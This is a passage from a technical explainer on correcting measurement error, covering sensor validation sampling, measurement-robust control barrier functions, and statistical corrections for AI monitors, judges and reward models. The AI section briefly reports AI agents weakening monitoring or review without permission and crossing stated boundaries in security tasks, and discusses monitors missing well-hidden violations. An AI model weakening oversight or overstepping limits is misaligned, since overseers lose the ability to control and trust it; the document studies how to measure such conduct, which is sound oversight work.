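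Bennett and colleagues found two methods that can handle differential error: multiple imputation and moment reconstruction. Multiple imputation treats the true states of unchecked cases as missing data and fills them in several times from a model that uses both the reading and the outcome. The engineer can fit that model only if the checked cases also have recorded outcomes, so checks made before the strain sensor arrived would not be enough.

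### Choosing which cases to check

When the error is not differential, checking the highest and lowest readings can work better than checking random ones, because points far apart fix a line more precisely than points close together. If the inspector checked the 50 highest and 50 lowest of 1,000 readings instead of 100 random ones, the standard error of the tank's calibration slope would fall from 0.05 to about 0.024.

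Nab and colleagues tested how much of this advantage remains in the final estimate. They simulated 5,000 data sets of 650 people for each of 40 scenarios and used regression calibration, with the true value wherever it was available.

| Share of people checked | Fall in mean squared error, ten bands | Fall in mean squared error, two ends |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 12% |
| 10% | 31% | 36% |

The gain came with more bias when the true values were skewed. The average true value at each reading then no longer follows a straight line, so a line fitted mainly to the highest and lowest readings is wrong in between. In one of the worst scenarios, with 10 per cent of people checked, both non-random designs underestimated the effect by 24.5 per cent, and their 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true effect only about 63 to 66 per cent of the time. Random checks overestimated the effect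 by 10 per cent, and their intervals contained it 83 per cent of the time. Nab and colleagues therefore recommend random checks for regression calibration in general.

### When unsafe states are rare

That advice concerns an average slope across the whole population. A safety engineer cares most about the few dangerous cases, but 1,000 random moments from the tank contain only about 23 unsafe ones.

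Tan and Heagerty (2019), in *Surrogate-guided sampling designs for classification of rare outcomes from electronic medical records*, study this problem for medical records that experts must read one by one. They use an easily obtained signal, such as a keyword, to decide which records to read. Suppose 10 per cent of patients have a condition, and the keyword flags 40 per cent of those patients and 5 per cent of everyone else. If experts read 250 flagged and 250 unflagged records, they will find about 134 cases. They would have to read about 1,340 random records to find as many. For this purpose, it is more important that a signal raises few false flags than that it catches every case.

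The gauge itself can serve as the signal for the tank. The figures below are for 1,000 checks from a log of 100,000 moments, 2,275 of them unsafe.

| Choice of checks | Unsafe moments found | Of these, with a reading of 60 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23 | 8 |
| 500 readings above 60, 500 at or below | 96 | 4 or 5 |
| 500 highest and 500 lowest readings | 261 | 0 |

The design in the bottom row finds by far the most unsafe moments, but it never checks the readings at which nearly nine in ten of all unsafe moments occur. An engineer using it would learn a great deal about the overpressures that the gauge detects but nothing about those it misses.

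Enriched samples also distort estimates of how well a rule works. In the sample with 500 checks on each side of 60, an alarm set at 60 misses 4 or 5 of 96 unsafe moments, or about 5 per cent, but its real false-safe rate is 36 per cent. To correct this, the engineer weights each checked moment by the inverse of its chance of selection. The log has 7,865 readings above 60, so each of those 500 checks stands for about 16 moments, while each check at or below 60 stands for about 184. The weighted counts are about 1,447 unsafe moments caught and 829 missed, which matches the real rate of 36 per cent.

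Weighting cannot correct for the design that checks only the highest and lowest readings, because the readings in the middle had no chance of selection. Lotspeich and Manschot note that methods based on a model, such as multiple imputation, can be used with this design, but the model then has to be right about cases that nobody checked. According to *Optimal Two‐Phase Sampling Designs for Generalized Raking Estimators*, augmented versions of weighting are generally more precise than the plain version.

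Finding more unsafe cases does not necessarily improve the estimate of the false-safe rate. With random checks, the estimate for the alarm at 60 bar has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Making 500 checks on each side of the alarm finds four times as many unsafe moments but fewer of the ones the alarm missed, so the standard error rises to about 11 points. Putting more checks just below the alarm works better. With 200 checks above 60 bar, 450 between 53.6 and 60, and 350 below 53.6, the standard error falls to about 8 points.

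Random checks are less useful when danger is rare, but they still have some value. If a fault makes the gauge show ordinary values during an overpressure, checking mainly high readings will mostly miss it, whereas 1,000 random checks will still include about 23 unsafe moments. It therefore makes sense to do some of the checks at random and the rest near the boundary.

How to choose the sample also depends on what the checks are for. Tan and Heagerty explain that an enriched sample can train a logistic regression without lasting bias if the model includes the signal used for selection, but that this does not hold for decision trees. Measures of accuracy need weighting unless they come from a random sample.

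Engineers rarely know in advance what kind of errors they will find, so they have reason to check in stages. *Optimal multiwave validation of secondary use data with outcome and exposure misclassification* (Lotspeich, Amorim and colleagues, 2023) derives staged designs for yes/no data with differential errors. The health-records study *Overcoming data challenges through enriched validation and targeted sampling* started with 52 patients, drawn equally from four groups defined by their outcome and an error-prone health score. The researchers used the errors they found to simulate several designs for the next wave, and the targeted designs were more precise than random sampling across a range of error rates.

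### Curved relations

With enough checks, an engineer can try to recover a curve instead of a line, but there is no settled choice of correction. *Methods for Adjusting for Covariate Measurement Error in Flexible Modeling* (Thiébaut, Perperoglou and colleagues, 2026) describes a blinded comparison in which one team generated data from known curves and separate teams tried to recover them without knowing their shapes. The organisers expected Bayesian methods and multiple imputation to do best and SIMEX to do worst.

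The results, published in June 2026, contradict that expectation. *Methods for adjusting for covariate measurement error in flexible modelling* (Sedki, Perperoglou and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 combinations of a correction and a type of curve on 1,500 data sets of 2,000 to 30,000 people each. The outcome was yes/no, the error variance was half the true variance or equal to it, and 250 or 750 people had a second reading. A version of SIMEX that extrapolates the height of the curve separately at each point performed best overall.

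The table gives the typical squared error, multiplied by 1,000, when each method used penalised splines, which are smooth curves built from joined pieces.

| True relation | SIMEX | Regression calibration | Bayesian | Multiple imputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-shaped | 5.9 | 85.7 | 36.2 | 33.5 |
| Straight line | 1.2 | 1.4 | 5.7 | 10.8 |
| Flat, then rising from a low threshold | 5.5 | 6.1 | 7.4 | 12.7 |
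| Flat, then rising steeply from a high threshold | 5.1 | 26.5 | 15.8 | 21.9 |
| Rising, then levelling off | 14.1 | 10.3 | 24.1 | 28.2 |

Regression calibration did well on the straight line but badly on the J-shape and the high threshold, the shapes most like a safety limit. No method was best in every case, and Sedki and colleagues cannot yet explain the ranking.

The two studies judged SIMEX by different criteria, so its success in the blinded comparison may not conflict with Nab and Groenwold's advice. Nab and Groenwold gave most weight to bias and coverage, on which SIMEX did poorly. Even in their simulations, its mean squared error was slightly lower than regression calibration's (0.005 against 0.006) because its estimates varied less. The blinded comparison used only squared error and did not assess confidence intervals.

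It is also unclear whether correction helps for some curves. In the first stage, which had one data set per curve, the organisers fitted splines to the noisy readings without correction. For the high threshold, these uncorrected curves were closer to the truth than every corrected one. Thiébaut and colleagues suggest that correction reduces bias but adds variance, which can outweigh the benefit. They did not repeat the uncorrected fits in the later stages.

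The main limitation for safety is that the organisers scored each curve only over the central 95 per cent of true values, to avoid unstable estimates in the tails. For the tank, that range runs from 40.2 to 59.8 bar, so it would leave out every unsafe pressure.

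## Safety margins that allow for sensor error

Corrections for bias try to recover the true relation between pressure and danger, and they are least reliable at the extreme pressures that matter most. An engineer can instead leave the error uncorrected and bound its size. If the tank's gauge is never more than 6 bar off, a reading of 54 bar or less guarantees a true pressure of at most 60. This holds whether the error is random, constant or worse during overpressures. The margin reduces output, because a tank at a harmless 49 bar may read 55 and have to stop.

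### Control barrier functions

A tank cannot release its pressure instantly, so the controller has to slow down before it reaches the limit. Engineers often arrange this with a control barrier function, which is a margin function h(x) that is zero or positive in safe states, combined with a limit on how fast the margin may shrink:

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. For the tank, h(x) = 60 − x, and α(h) could be 0.1h per minute. The pressure may then rise by at most 1 bar per minute at 50 bar, by at most 0.1 at 59, and not at all at 60. A system that starts in a safe state and always satisfies the rule stays safe. h qualifies only if every safe state has at least one action that satisfies the rule.

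To apply the rule to actions, engineers split the rate of change into two parts:

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u ≥ −α(h(x))

The first term is the rate at which the margin changes on its own, and the second is the effect of the action u. From the actions that satisfy the inequality, a safety filter picks the one closest to the ordinary controller's choice. Every term depends on the true state x, which the filter does not have.

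### The measurement-robust version

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, put the estimated state x̂ into the inequality and demand a surplus:

L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂)·u − ε(A + B|u|) ≥ −α(h(x̂))

The number ε is the largest possible error in the estimate. A measures how steeply the margin's drift and α(h) vary with the state, and B measures the same for the effect of the action. If a term changes by at most 3 per unit of state and the estimate is at most 0.2 off, that term is at most 0.6 off. B is multiplied by the size of the action because an error in the action's estimated effect matters more when the action is large.

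If the tank's valve sets the rate of pressure rise directly, the rule u ≤ 0.1(60 − x) becomes u ≤ 0.1(60 − ε − x̂). With ε = 6, this is the old rule applied to x̂, with the limit lowered from 60 to 54.

Dean and colleagues prove that a sufficiently smooth controller that always satisfies the robust inequality keeps the true state safe, provided that the error never exceeds ε. Such a controller needs a suitable action to exist everywhere. This is certain if the error at each safe state is below the larger of

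|L_g h(x)| / 2B and (L_f h(x) + α(h(x))) / 2A

The first figure is high where actions have a strong and predictable effect on the margin, and the second is high where the system stays safe without help. When the error exceeds both, the filter may find no acceptable action. Engineers therefore often let the filter violate the inequality slightly, with a heavy penalty on the violation, which gives up the strict guarantee. The survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022) describes robust barrier functions as strictly harder to construct than ordinary ones.

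For a learned perception system, Dean and colleagues model the error bound as

Lγ + σ / √n

where n is the number of training examples within a distance γ of the current state, σ reflects noise in the training labels and L reflects how quickly the right answer changes between neighbouring states. Four times as many nearby examples halve the second term. Engineers should therefore collect the most data where the filter tolerates the least error. The result behind this formula holds with high probability at any one state, which is weaker than holding at all states at once.

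They tested the method on a simulated Segway that had to stay close to upright. In one test, they subtracted a constant 0.2 from the measured pitch angle. In the other, they estimated position and pitch from camera images, using a program trained on 800 images labelled by a noisy sensor. In both tests, the Segway left the safe set under the ordinary filter but stayed inside it under the robust filter with ε = 0.2. Each result comes from a single run. In the camera test, the error under the robust filter reached 0.201, slightly above ε, so the theorem did not strictly cover that run.

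The theory also assumes that each image corresponds to exactly one state, but colour images of wax do not. The same image can match a range of temperatures, from safe to unsafe, so a filter that allowed for all of them would never leave the pan on the hotplate.

### Too little caution or too much

*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compares several ways of adding a margin. One, from *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025), adds a term whose strength the engineer chooses without knowing the size of the error. Its guarantee covers only small errors, and making the term very strong causes the controls to fluctuate. Another filter accepts only actions that are safe in every state compatible with the estimate. This can leave a robot heading for a pillar unable to steer around it, because steering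 left is correct for some of those states and wrong for others.

The paper's own filter assumes the worst case for the margin's drift but uses the estimate as it is for the action's effect, so the robot can commit to one side. A check afterwards shows whether the chosen action is certain to be safe. A second version uses a trained neural network to supply the margin. This version is faster and less cautious but has no guarantee. The table gives results for a simulated quadcopter at one of the larger error levels, with 1,000 runs per filter.

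| Filter | Unsafe runs | Runs that ran out of time | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier function | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
| Extra term, weak setting | 15.5% | 0% | 0.51 ms |
| Extra term, strong setting | 3.8% | 0% | 0.59 ms |
| Safe in every compatible state | 0% | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
| Worst case for drift only | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Learned margin | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

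Rober and colleagues also sent a robot dog past two obstacles. Its position estimate fell up to 18 per cent short of the distance it had walked, and they added a sideways error of 15 cm. The robot avoided both obstacles in 7 of 10 runs with the ordinary filter and in all 10 with the learned margin. They knew about both errors in advance and had set the error bound to cover them.

### Assuming the riskiest compatible state

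A single number ε applies equally to all readings and directions. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) instead learn a separate set of possible true states for each output of a perception system. For the gauge that jams at 58 bar, the set for a reading of 58 could include a true pressure of 62, while the set for a reading of 50 could contain only 50.

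Their simulated car follows another car along a lane, using one neural network to find the car ahead and another to find the lane. The correction works as follows:

1. In three hours of simulated driving in 20 kinds of weather, they collected about 5,000 pairs of a perception output and the true state.
2. They trained a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random, to predict the true state from the output. Querying it many times gives many answers, which form the set.
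3. During driving, the program picks the riskiest state in the set, meaning the one closest to a collision, to the lane's edge or to facing across the road. The controller then acts as if that state were true.

Miao and colleagues prove that the car stays safe if the set always contains the true state and if any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. The second condition suits braking better than steering, because a car near the left edge of its lane and a car near the right edge need opposite actions.

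The tests covered 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the two perception networks, it was unsafe in all 45 scenarios with fog or rain but safe in the other nine. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe (73 per cent) and lengthened the drives by only 2.8 per cent on average.

In the other 12 scenarios, the true state fell outside the learned set. Nine of these failures involved the same controller, and none involved the simplest one. The reliability of a learned set may therefore depend on where the controller takes the car. The set contained the true state in 91.2 per cent of test readings, but that single percentage cannot measure this dependence.

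### Constraints with a part that nobody observes

Sometimes the constraint's own value is uncertain. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* considers a clinic that tries new treatments and wants each patient to do about as well as on standard care. The clinic sees the result of the new treatment but never learns how the same patient would have done on standard care.

The method predicts the missing result from records of standard care and uses conformal prediction to add a margin, so that the true value exceeds the resulting upper bound with a probability of at most ε. A treatment counts as acceptable if its result, plus a tolerance chosen by the clinic, reaches that bound. Because the bound itself can fail, the program has to aim for fewer violations than the clinic allows. If the clinic allows a share α, the target is

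α′ = (α − ε) / (1 − ε)

With α = 5 per cent and ε = 1 per cent, the target is about 4 per cent. With four estimated quantities, each with its own ε of 1 per cent, the target drops to about 1 per cent.

In experiments with a chemical reaction simulator and a set of film ratings, violations stayed below the permitted 10 per cent. The guarantee held with noisier data or a worse predictor, but the program fell back on the standard option more often. The guarantee failed when the cases changed and the program did not reweight its old records to match.

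### A margin for the tank

The tank's gauge has normally distributed error, which is unbounded, so no margin can cover every possible error. The engineer has to choose an acceptable probability of missing an unsafe pressure, as with the conformal threshold for the pouring robot. Suppose a true pressure of exactly 60 bar may go unnoticed 1 per cent of the time. The error falls more than 2.33 standard deviations below zero 1 per cent of the time. With a standard deviation of 5 bar, the margin is 2.33 × 5 ≈ 11.6 bar, and the tank must stop at any reading above 48.4 bar.

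| Chance that a pressure of exactly 60 bar goes unnoticed | Alarm point (bar) | Share of time the tank stops needlessly | Unsafe moments missed, out of 2,275 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51.8 | 38% | 61 |
| 1% | 48.4 | 57% | 11 |
| 0.1% | 44.5 | 76% | 1 |
| One in a million | 36.2 | 95% | Fewer than 1 |

With a margin that misses a pressure of 60 bar 1 per cent of the time, the tank stops needlessly more than half the time. The cost-based alarm at 53.6 bar sounds only 31 per cent of the time, because its threshold reflects how rare overpressures are. The margin does not depend on how often they occur, so it remains valid when the mix of pressures changes. If the plant raises its mean pressure to 55 bar, a pressure of 60 bar still goes unnoticed only 1 per cent of the time, but the tank stops 83 per cent of the time.

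Only a better measurement can reduce both kinds of mistake. Averaging four readings with independent errors halves the margin, and the tank then stops needlessly 20 per cent of the time instead of 57 per cent.

### Bounds from thin data

Engineers usually estimate an error bound from past checks, which contain few dangerous cases. For example, the gauge that jams at 58 bar is exact below that pressure. An inspector who makes 100 random checks has a 10 per cent chance of finding no pressure above 60 bar. In that case, the largest recorded error is at most 2 bar, which puts the alarm point at 58 bar or higher. The alarm never sounds because the gauge never reads above 58.

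Unfamiliar inputs cause similar problems for learned perception. In *ATOM-CBF*, Yun and Azizan (2025) trained a network to locate small round obstacles from laser scans, then tested it on large squares, triangles and stars. With an ordinary barrier function and no margin, a simulated car's collision rate rose from 0 to 18 per cent. A simulated four-legged robot trained on clear images of a sphere collided in 2 per cent of runs with a sphere in clear conditions and 97 per cent with a cube in fog.

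The safety margin grows with the network's uncertainty about the current input. It equals an uncertainty score multiplied by the worst ratio of error to uncertainty in the calibration data, after removing cases with unusual scores. This margin eliminated collisions in both simulations, but the result depended heavily on the score. The car got stuck in 66.3 per cent of runs when the score measured disagreement among several networks, but in only 3.9 per cent when it compared each input with the training data.

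The more successful version did not have a valid error bound. Its margin covered the true distance to the obstacle only 21 per cent of the time, so its 1,000 runs without a collision are evidence only about those obstacles and that car. Yun and Azizan acknowledge that the method relies on the score to recognise unfamiliar inputs. A misleading input that looks familiar would get a small margin.

### A margin around the wrong limit

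A bound on the gauge's error does not help if the limit itself is wrong. Suppose an engineer mistakes the learned alarm point of 70 bar for the tank's true limit and subtracts the margin of 11.6 bar. The tank then stops only at readings above 58.4 bar, so a pressure of 60 bar goes unnoticed 37 per cent of the time instead of the intended 1 per cent.

An error in a learned safety rule needs a bound of its own. He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, derive one for a program that learns to score each combination of state and action. If the score is never more than ε away from a valid one, and the score comes from a known barrier function, it is enough to tighten the original constraint by

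2βε / (1 − β)

and relax the learned rule by a related amount, so that the controller always has an action to choose. Here β is the largest share of a violation that can remain one step after the best corrective action. The constraint tightens by 2ε when β is 0.5 and by 18ε when it is 0.9. As β approaches 1, the set of permitted states can shrink to nothing.

He et al. assume that the program sees the true state and knows the original constraint, so their bound covers errors in learning to stay within a limit but not errors in the limit itself. If the tank's engineer knew that the learned limit might be 10 bar too high, subtracting another 10 bar would bring the alarm back to 48.4 bar. To know this, the engineer would need someone to compare the learned limit with true pressures.

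## Checking AI judges and reward models against a few trusted labels

A company may run an AI agent millions of times, and nobody can read all the transcripts. A second model, the monitor, cheaply labels every transcript, and people check a few. The monitor corresponds to the tank's gauge and the people to its inspector. The true state X is whether the agent broke a rule, the proxy W is the monitor's flag, and the transcripts that people read are the validation subsample. An oversight signal is any score that people use to judge, train or monitor an AI system, such as a monitor's flag or a reward model's output.

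People can use the checked cases to estimate how often violations happen, or to correct the signal so that it judges individual cases better. Companies want to know the violation rate before they release a model, and *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* aims to provide it. The rate is often low. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, AI judges read real coding sessions and found that the agent seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9 per cent of them.

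Suppose, then, that an agent breaks a rule in 2 per cent of its transcripts. The monitor has a sensitivity of 0.6, meaning that it flags 60 per cent of violations, and a specificity of 0.98, meaning that it correctly passes 98 per cent of innocent transcripts. People check 1,000 transcripts chosen at random, and the monitor labels a very large number that nobody checks. On average, the 1,000 break down like this:

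| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| No violation | 19.6 | 960.4 | 980 |
| Total | 31.6 | 968.4 | 1,000 |

The monitor flags 3.16 per cent of transcripts, which is more than 1.5 times the true violation rate. Only 38 per cent of its flags are correct.

### Correcting for sensitivity and specificity

The flag rate follows from the label-flip equation for wrong labels, with 1 − sensitivity as μ and 1 − specificity as ν. Solving that equation for the true rate gives

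true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, it gives (0.0316 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.58 = 0.02, the correct rate.

The formula assumes that the monitor's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the unchecked transcripts as in the cases used to measure them. It still works if the share of violations changes. If violations rise to 5 per cent next month and the error rates stay the same, the monitor will flag 4.9 per cent of transcripts and the old correction will give 5 per cent. But if specificity falls from 0.98 to 0.97 while the true rate stays at 2 per cent, the old correction gives 3.7 per cent. A much larger drop in sensitivity, from 0.6 to 0.5, only lowers the estimate to 1.7 per cent.

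When violations are rare, false alarms matter most. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system at Pinterest that uses a language model to label a sample of content every day. If 0.1 per cent of views go to violating content, a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent makes about half of the detections false. They measure the labeller's error rates on cases drawn by the same sampling design as the main sample, because a convenient test set can give the wrong rates. They publish the uncorrected figure as long as the false-positive rate stays below about a tenth of that figure.

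An AI judge's measured accuracy can depend heavily on which cases are checked. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents security-testing tasks that they could complete only by crossing a stated boundary, so completing a task proved a violation. An AI judge looked for violations in the other runs. On 100 runs labelled by five people, the judge had a specificity of 65.4 per cent. On a fresh sample of 100 runs from the main experiment, labelled by one expert who could not see the judge's verdicts, its specificity was 90.5 per cent after reweighting.

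Caldwell and colleagues used the second figure, which lowered the estimated share of runs with a violation from 30.0 to 22.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. With the first figure, the formula would have given a negative rate of hidden violations for six of the eight models, even though the expert confirmed 36 of the 50 flagged runs. The judge's measured sensitivity was 100 per cent on both sets, but this estimate is uncertain. The expert found no violations in the 50 runs that the judge had passed, but because the judge passed more than twice as many runs as it flagged, a true sensitivity of about 82 per cent could also have produced that result.

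The formula also fails when the judge flags nothing, because the corrected rate then cannot be above zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Analysts sometimes also have to apply error rates to cases unlike those they checked. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a judge's error rates on pairs of items that involved AI reviewers and applied them to pairs from two human reviewers, a step it calls "plausible but untested".

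### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced another correction in 2023, called prediction-powered inference. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust for the luck of the draw:

estimate = violation rate in the checked set + k × (flag rate in the unchecked set − flag rate in the checked set)

Suppose the 1,000 checked transcripts contain 17 violations and 26 flags. The flag rate is 2.6 per cent in this sample and 3.16 per cent in the other transcripts, so the sample probably contains too few violations as well. The original method sets the weight k to 1, which raises the estimate from 1.7 to 2.26 per cent. A later version, PPI++, chooses k to make the estimate as precise as possible.

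This method assumes nothing about how the judge errs. The judge may make more mistakes on some topics than others, or err differently on violations, which is the kind of differential error that makes regression calibration fail. If the judge flags nothing, the adjustment is zero and the estimate comes from the human labels alone. The method does require the checked set to be drawn at random from the same population as the unchecked one. If violations rise to 5 per cent and the company reuses last month's human labels, the estimate is only 3.7 per cent with k = 1, and 2.6 per cent with the best weight. The sensitivity-specificity correction would have given the right estimate in this case.

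*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the precision of each method. For the monitor, with a very large unchecked set, these formulas give the following standard errors. The last column shows how many human labels would be needed to get the same precision without the monitor.

| Method | Standard error (percentage points) | Equivalent human labels |
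|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.44 | 1,000 |
| Sensitivity-specificity correction | 0.84 | 275 |
| Prediction-powered inference, k = 1 | 0.52 | 710 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best k | 0.39 | 1,270 |

The company would do better ignoring the monitor than using either of the two middle methods. Most flags are false alarms, so the number of flags in the checked set varies mainly for reasons unrelated to violations. With k = 1, all of that variation enters the estimate.

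The best weight, k, is the chance of a violation in a flagged transcript minus the chance in an unflagged one. Those chances are 38 per cent and 0.8 per cent, so k should be about 0.37. Setting k to 1 helps only when the difference is more than 50 percentage points. The company has to estimate k from about 32 flagged transcripts and will typically be off by about 0.09, but this hardly affects the precision.

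### How much human work a judge saves

Chen and colleagues prove that the order in the table holds for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. With large random samples, prediction-powered inference with k = 1 is always more precise than the sensitivity-specificity correction, and using the best weight is at least as precise as either. For yes/no labels, no other standard method improves on the best weight without further assumptions. For graded scores, such as ratings from 1 to 5, a single weight may not be enough, and analysts can then gain precision by fitting a curve that predicts the human label from the score.

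In simulations with 2,000 cases, of which people labelled between 20 and 200 on average, the best weight usually gave confidence intervals 35 to 55 per cent narrower than k = 1 did. When the judge was right only 60 per cent of the time, the sensitivity-specificity correction gave intervals about ten times as wide as the best weight did.

They also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models. Two AI judges predicted the votes for three pairs of models, and the researchers used a random tenth of the human votes for correction. The 90 per cent intervals for a model's win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with the best weight, 0.35 to 0.44 with k = 1, and 0.76 to 0.96 with the sensitivity-specificity correction. A win rate must lie between 0 and 1, so the sensitivity-specificity intervals rule out few values. Without correction, the intervals for some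 pairings never contained the true rate.

The comparison doesn't include a baseline that uses only the human votes. A tenth of the data is 41 to 49 votes, for which the usual formula gives a confidence interval at most about 0.26 wide. These judges may therefore have saved no human work.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, studied when an AI judge reduces the number of human labels needed. Eight models judged one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, which made 56 pairings. With the sensitivity-specificity correction, only 6 pairings needed fewer human labels than random checking on MMLU-Pro, a text benchmark, and none did on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. Even those 6 might not save work in practice, because the calculation leaves out the effort of finding enough right and wrong answers to measure the judge's error rates.

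A judge's accuracy was a poor guide to its value. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as random checking. GPT-5.5 gets about 81 per cent of these questions right, so a judge that accepted every answer would be almost as accurate but useless. Some of these poor results come from the correction method used, because weighted prediction-powered inference can shrink k, the weight on the judge's labels, towards zero and so should rarely do much worse than human labels alone.

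An informative judge modestly reduces the number of human labels needed. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) combined 30 human-labelled search queries with 60,000 judged by a language model. The standard error fell from 4.45 to 3.50, about what 48 human-labelled queries would give without the judge. Judging only 3,000 queries worked nearly as well, because the small human-labelled sample had become the main source of error.

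Analysts can also get more from a judge by keeping its probabilities instead of reducing them to yes or no. *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested this with three language models on three collections of text. After correction with human labels and k = 1, probabilities gave errors 3.4 to 20.8 per cent smaller than yes/no labels did. When the researchers fitted a model to predict the human label from the judge's output, the gain was only 0.6 to 4.1 per cent. Some of the larger gain may therefore have come from probabilities giving doubtful labels less weight, which a good choice of k also does.

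### When the human labels are wrong too

All these methods treat the human label as the truth. Suppose instead that reviewers catch 90 per cent of violations and wrongly report 1 per cent of innocent transcripts. They will report violations in

0.9 × 2% + 0.01 × 98% = 2.78%

of transcripts. Both corrections then converge on 2.78 per cent instead of 2, however many transcripts people check. The difference of 0.78 points is twice the standard error of the best method.

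The monitor's measured sensitivity is distorted even more. About a third of the transcripts that reviewers label as violations are not violations, and the monitor correctly passes most of these. If its errors are unrelated to the reviewers' errors, its sensitivity will appear to be 40 per cent instead of 60.

Choi and colleagues show that the same correction can be applied again, using the reviewers' own sensitivity and specificity. This requires some cases where the truth has been established more carefully, for example by having experts settle disagreements, because one fallible label per transcript is not enough to estimate how often the reviewers are wrong. Uncertainty about the reviewers' error rates also limits precision, however many ordinary labels are added.

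To recover the monitor's error rates, Choi and colleagues must also assume that human and monitor errors are independent once the truth is known. This assumption can easily fail, because both may miss a well-hidden violation. Suppose reviewers never accuse an innocent agent but miss 2 of the 20 violations, and the monitor misses the same 2. The monitor then appears to catch 12 of 18 violations, or 67 per cent, and the estimated violation rate is 1.8 per cent. No one could tell from the labels that two violations are missing. Choi and colleagues derive this part of their method mathematically and do not test it on real reviewers.

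### Asking the same judge ten times

When trusted labels are expensive, developers might instead ask a judge about each case several times. If there are enough ratings and their errors are independent, a latent class model can estimate the judge's error rates without trusted labels. The model treats the true label as unknown and finds the error rates that best explain the pattern of ratings.

Zhang and Martinez, in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (first posted in 2025 and revised in 2026), tested whether repeated ratings are independent. They asked seven open models, under three different prompts, to decide whether answers to reasoning questions were correct. Each model rated each of 250 answers ten times per prompt. If ρ is the correlation between two ratings of the same answer, N ratings are worth

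N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. On the 150 answers that were evenly split between right and wrong, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. More ratings would hardly help, because the formula never exceeds 1/ρ.

The correlation also biases the standard latent class model. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.6 made independent errors, it would flag a violation in about six of ten runs. When its errors repeat, it flags some violations in all ten runs and others in none, and the latent class model treats this consistency as accuracy. The latent class model underestimated the judge's total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and set of answers, and its 95 per cent intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers never contained the value calculated from human labels.

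Zhang and Martinez propose a model in which each answer has its own chance of being accepted, drawn from a beta distribution whose spread depends on ρ. The model generally needs at least five ratings per answer. Its intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers contained the value from human labels in 19 of 21 combinations on the evenly split answers, but in only 12 of 21 on a harder set. Most failures came from judges that accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones, a case the model's assumptions exclude. In simulations with ρ = 0.9, the model's estimate was still only about 0.06 when the total error rate was 0.25.

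For judges that were better than chance, adding trusted labels for 10 per cent of the answers cut the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 12.2 to 2.7 percentage points. This somewhat overstates the benefit, because the researchers made sure that the labelled answers had nearly the same mix of right and wrong as the whole set. The labels did not help with single answers, where the chance that the model ranked a right answer above a wrong one fell from 81 to 75 per cent.

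### Repairing a reward model

A company that trains an agent on a reward model's scores needs a better reward model, because training uses the score of each response and correcting the violation rate doesn't change those scores. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses trusted labels to correct the labels the reward model learns from.

CleanRM is based on the observation that people make more mistakes on some examples than on others. If a user asks for a meeting at 10 and the assistant books it for 2, nearly everyone will mark the response as bad. People are less consistent when one response gives practical help and another gives sympathy. CleanRM therefore gives each example x its own flip rates, μ(x) for a good response labelled "bad" and ν(x) for a bad response labelled "good".

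The method has four steps:

1. A small network guesses μ and ν for every example with a noisy label.
2. The program uses these guesses to undo the noise on average. A label r of 1 ("good") or 0 ("bad") becomes (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν). With μ = 0.2 and ν = 0.05, "good" becomes 1.27 and "bad" becomes −0.07. Since 80 per cent of good responses are labelled "good", their average is 0.8 × 1.27 − 0.2 × 0.07 = 1, as it should be.
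3. The program matches the corrected examples with the trusted ones at the lowest total cost, a technique called optimal transport. A match is cheap if the two texts are similar and their labels agree. The network adjusts its guesses to make the total cost lower.
4. The reward model trains on all the noisy examples with a corrected loss.

The loss measures how badly a prediction fits a label. If ℓ₁ is the loss when the label is "good" and ℓ₀ the loss when it is "bad", the corrected versions are

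for a "good" label: ((1 − ν)ℓ₁ − μℓ₀) / (1 − μ − ν)

for a "bad" label: ((1 − μ)ℓ₀ − νℓ₁) / (1 − μ − ν)

With the same flip rates, the corrected loss for a "good" label is 1.27ℓ₁ − 0.27ℓ₀. The corrected loss, averaged over the possible flips, equals the loss on the true label.

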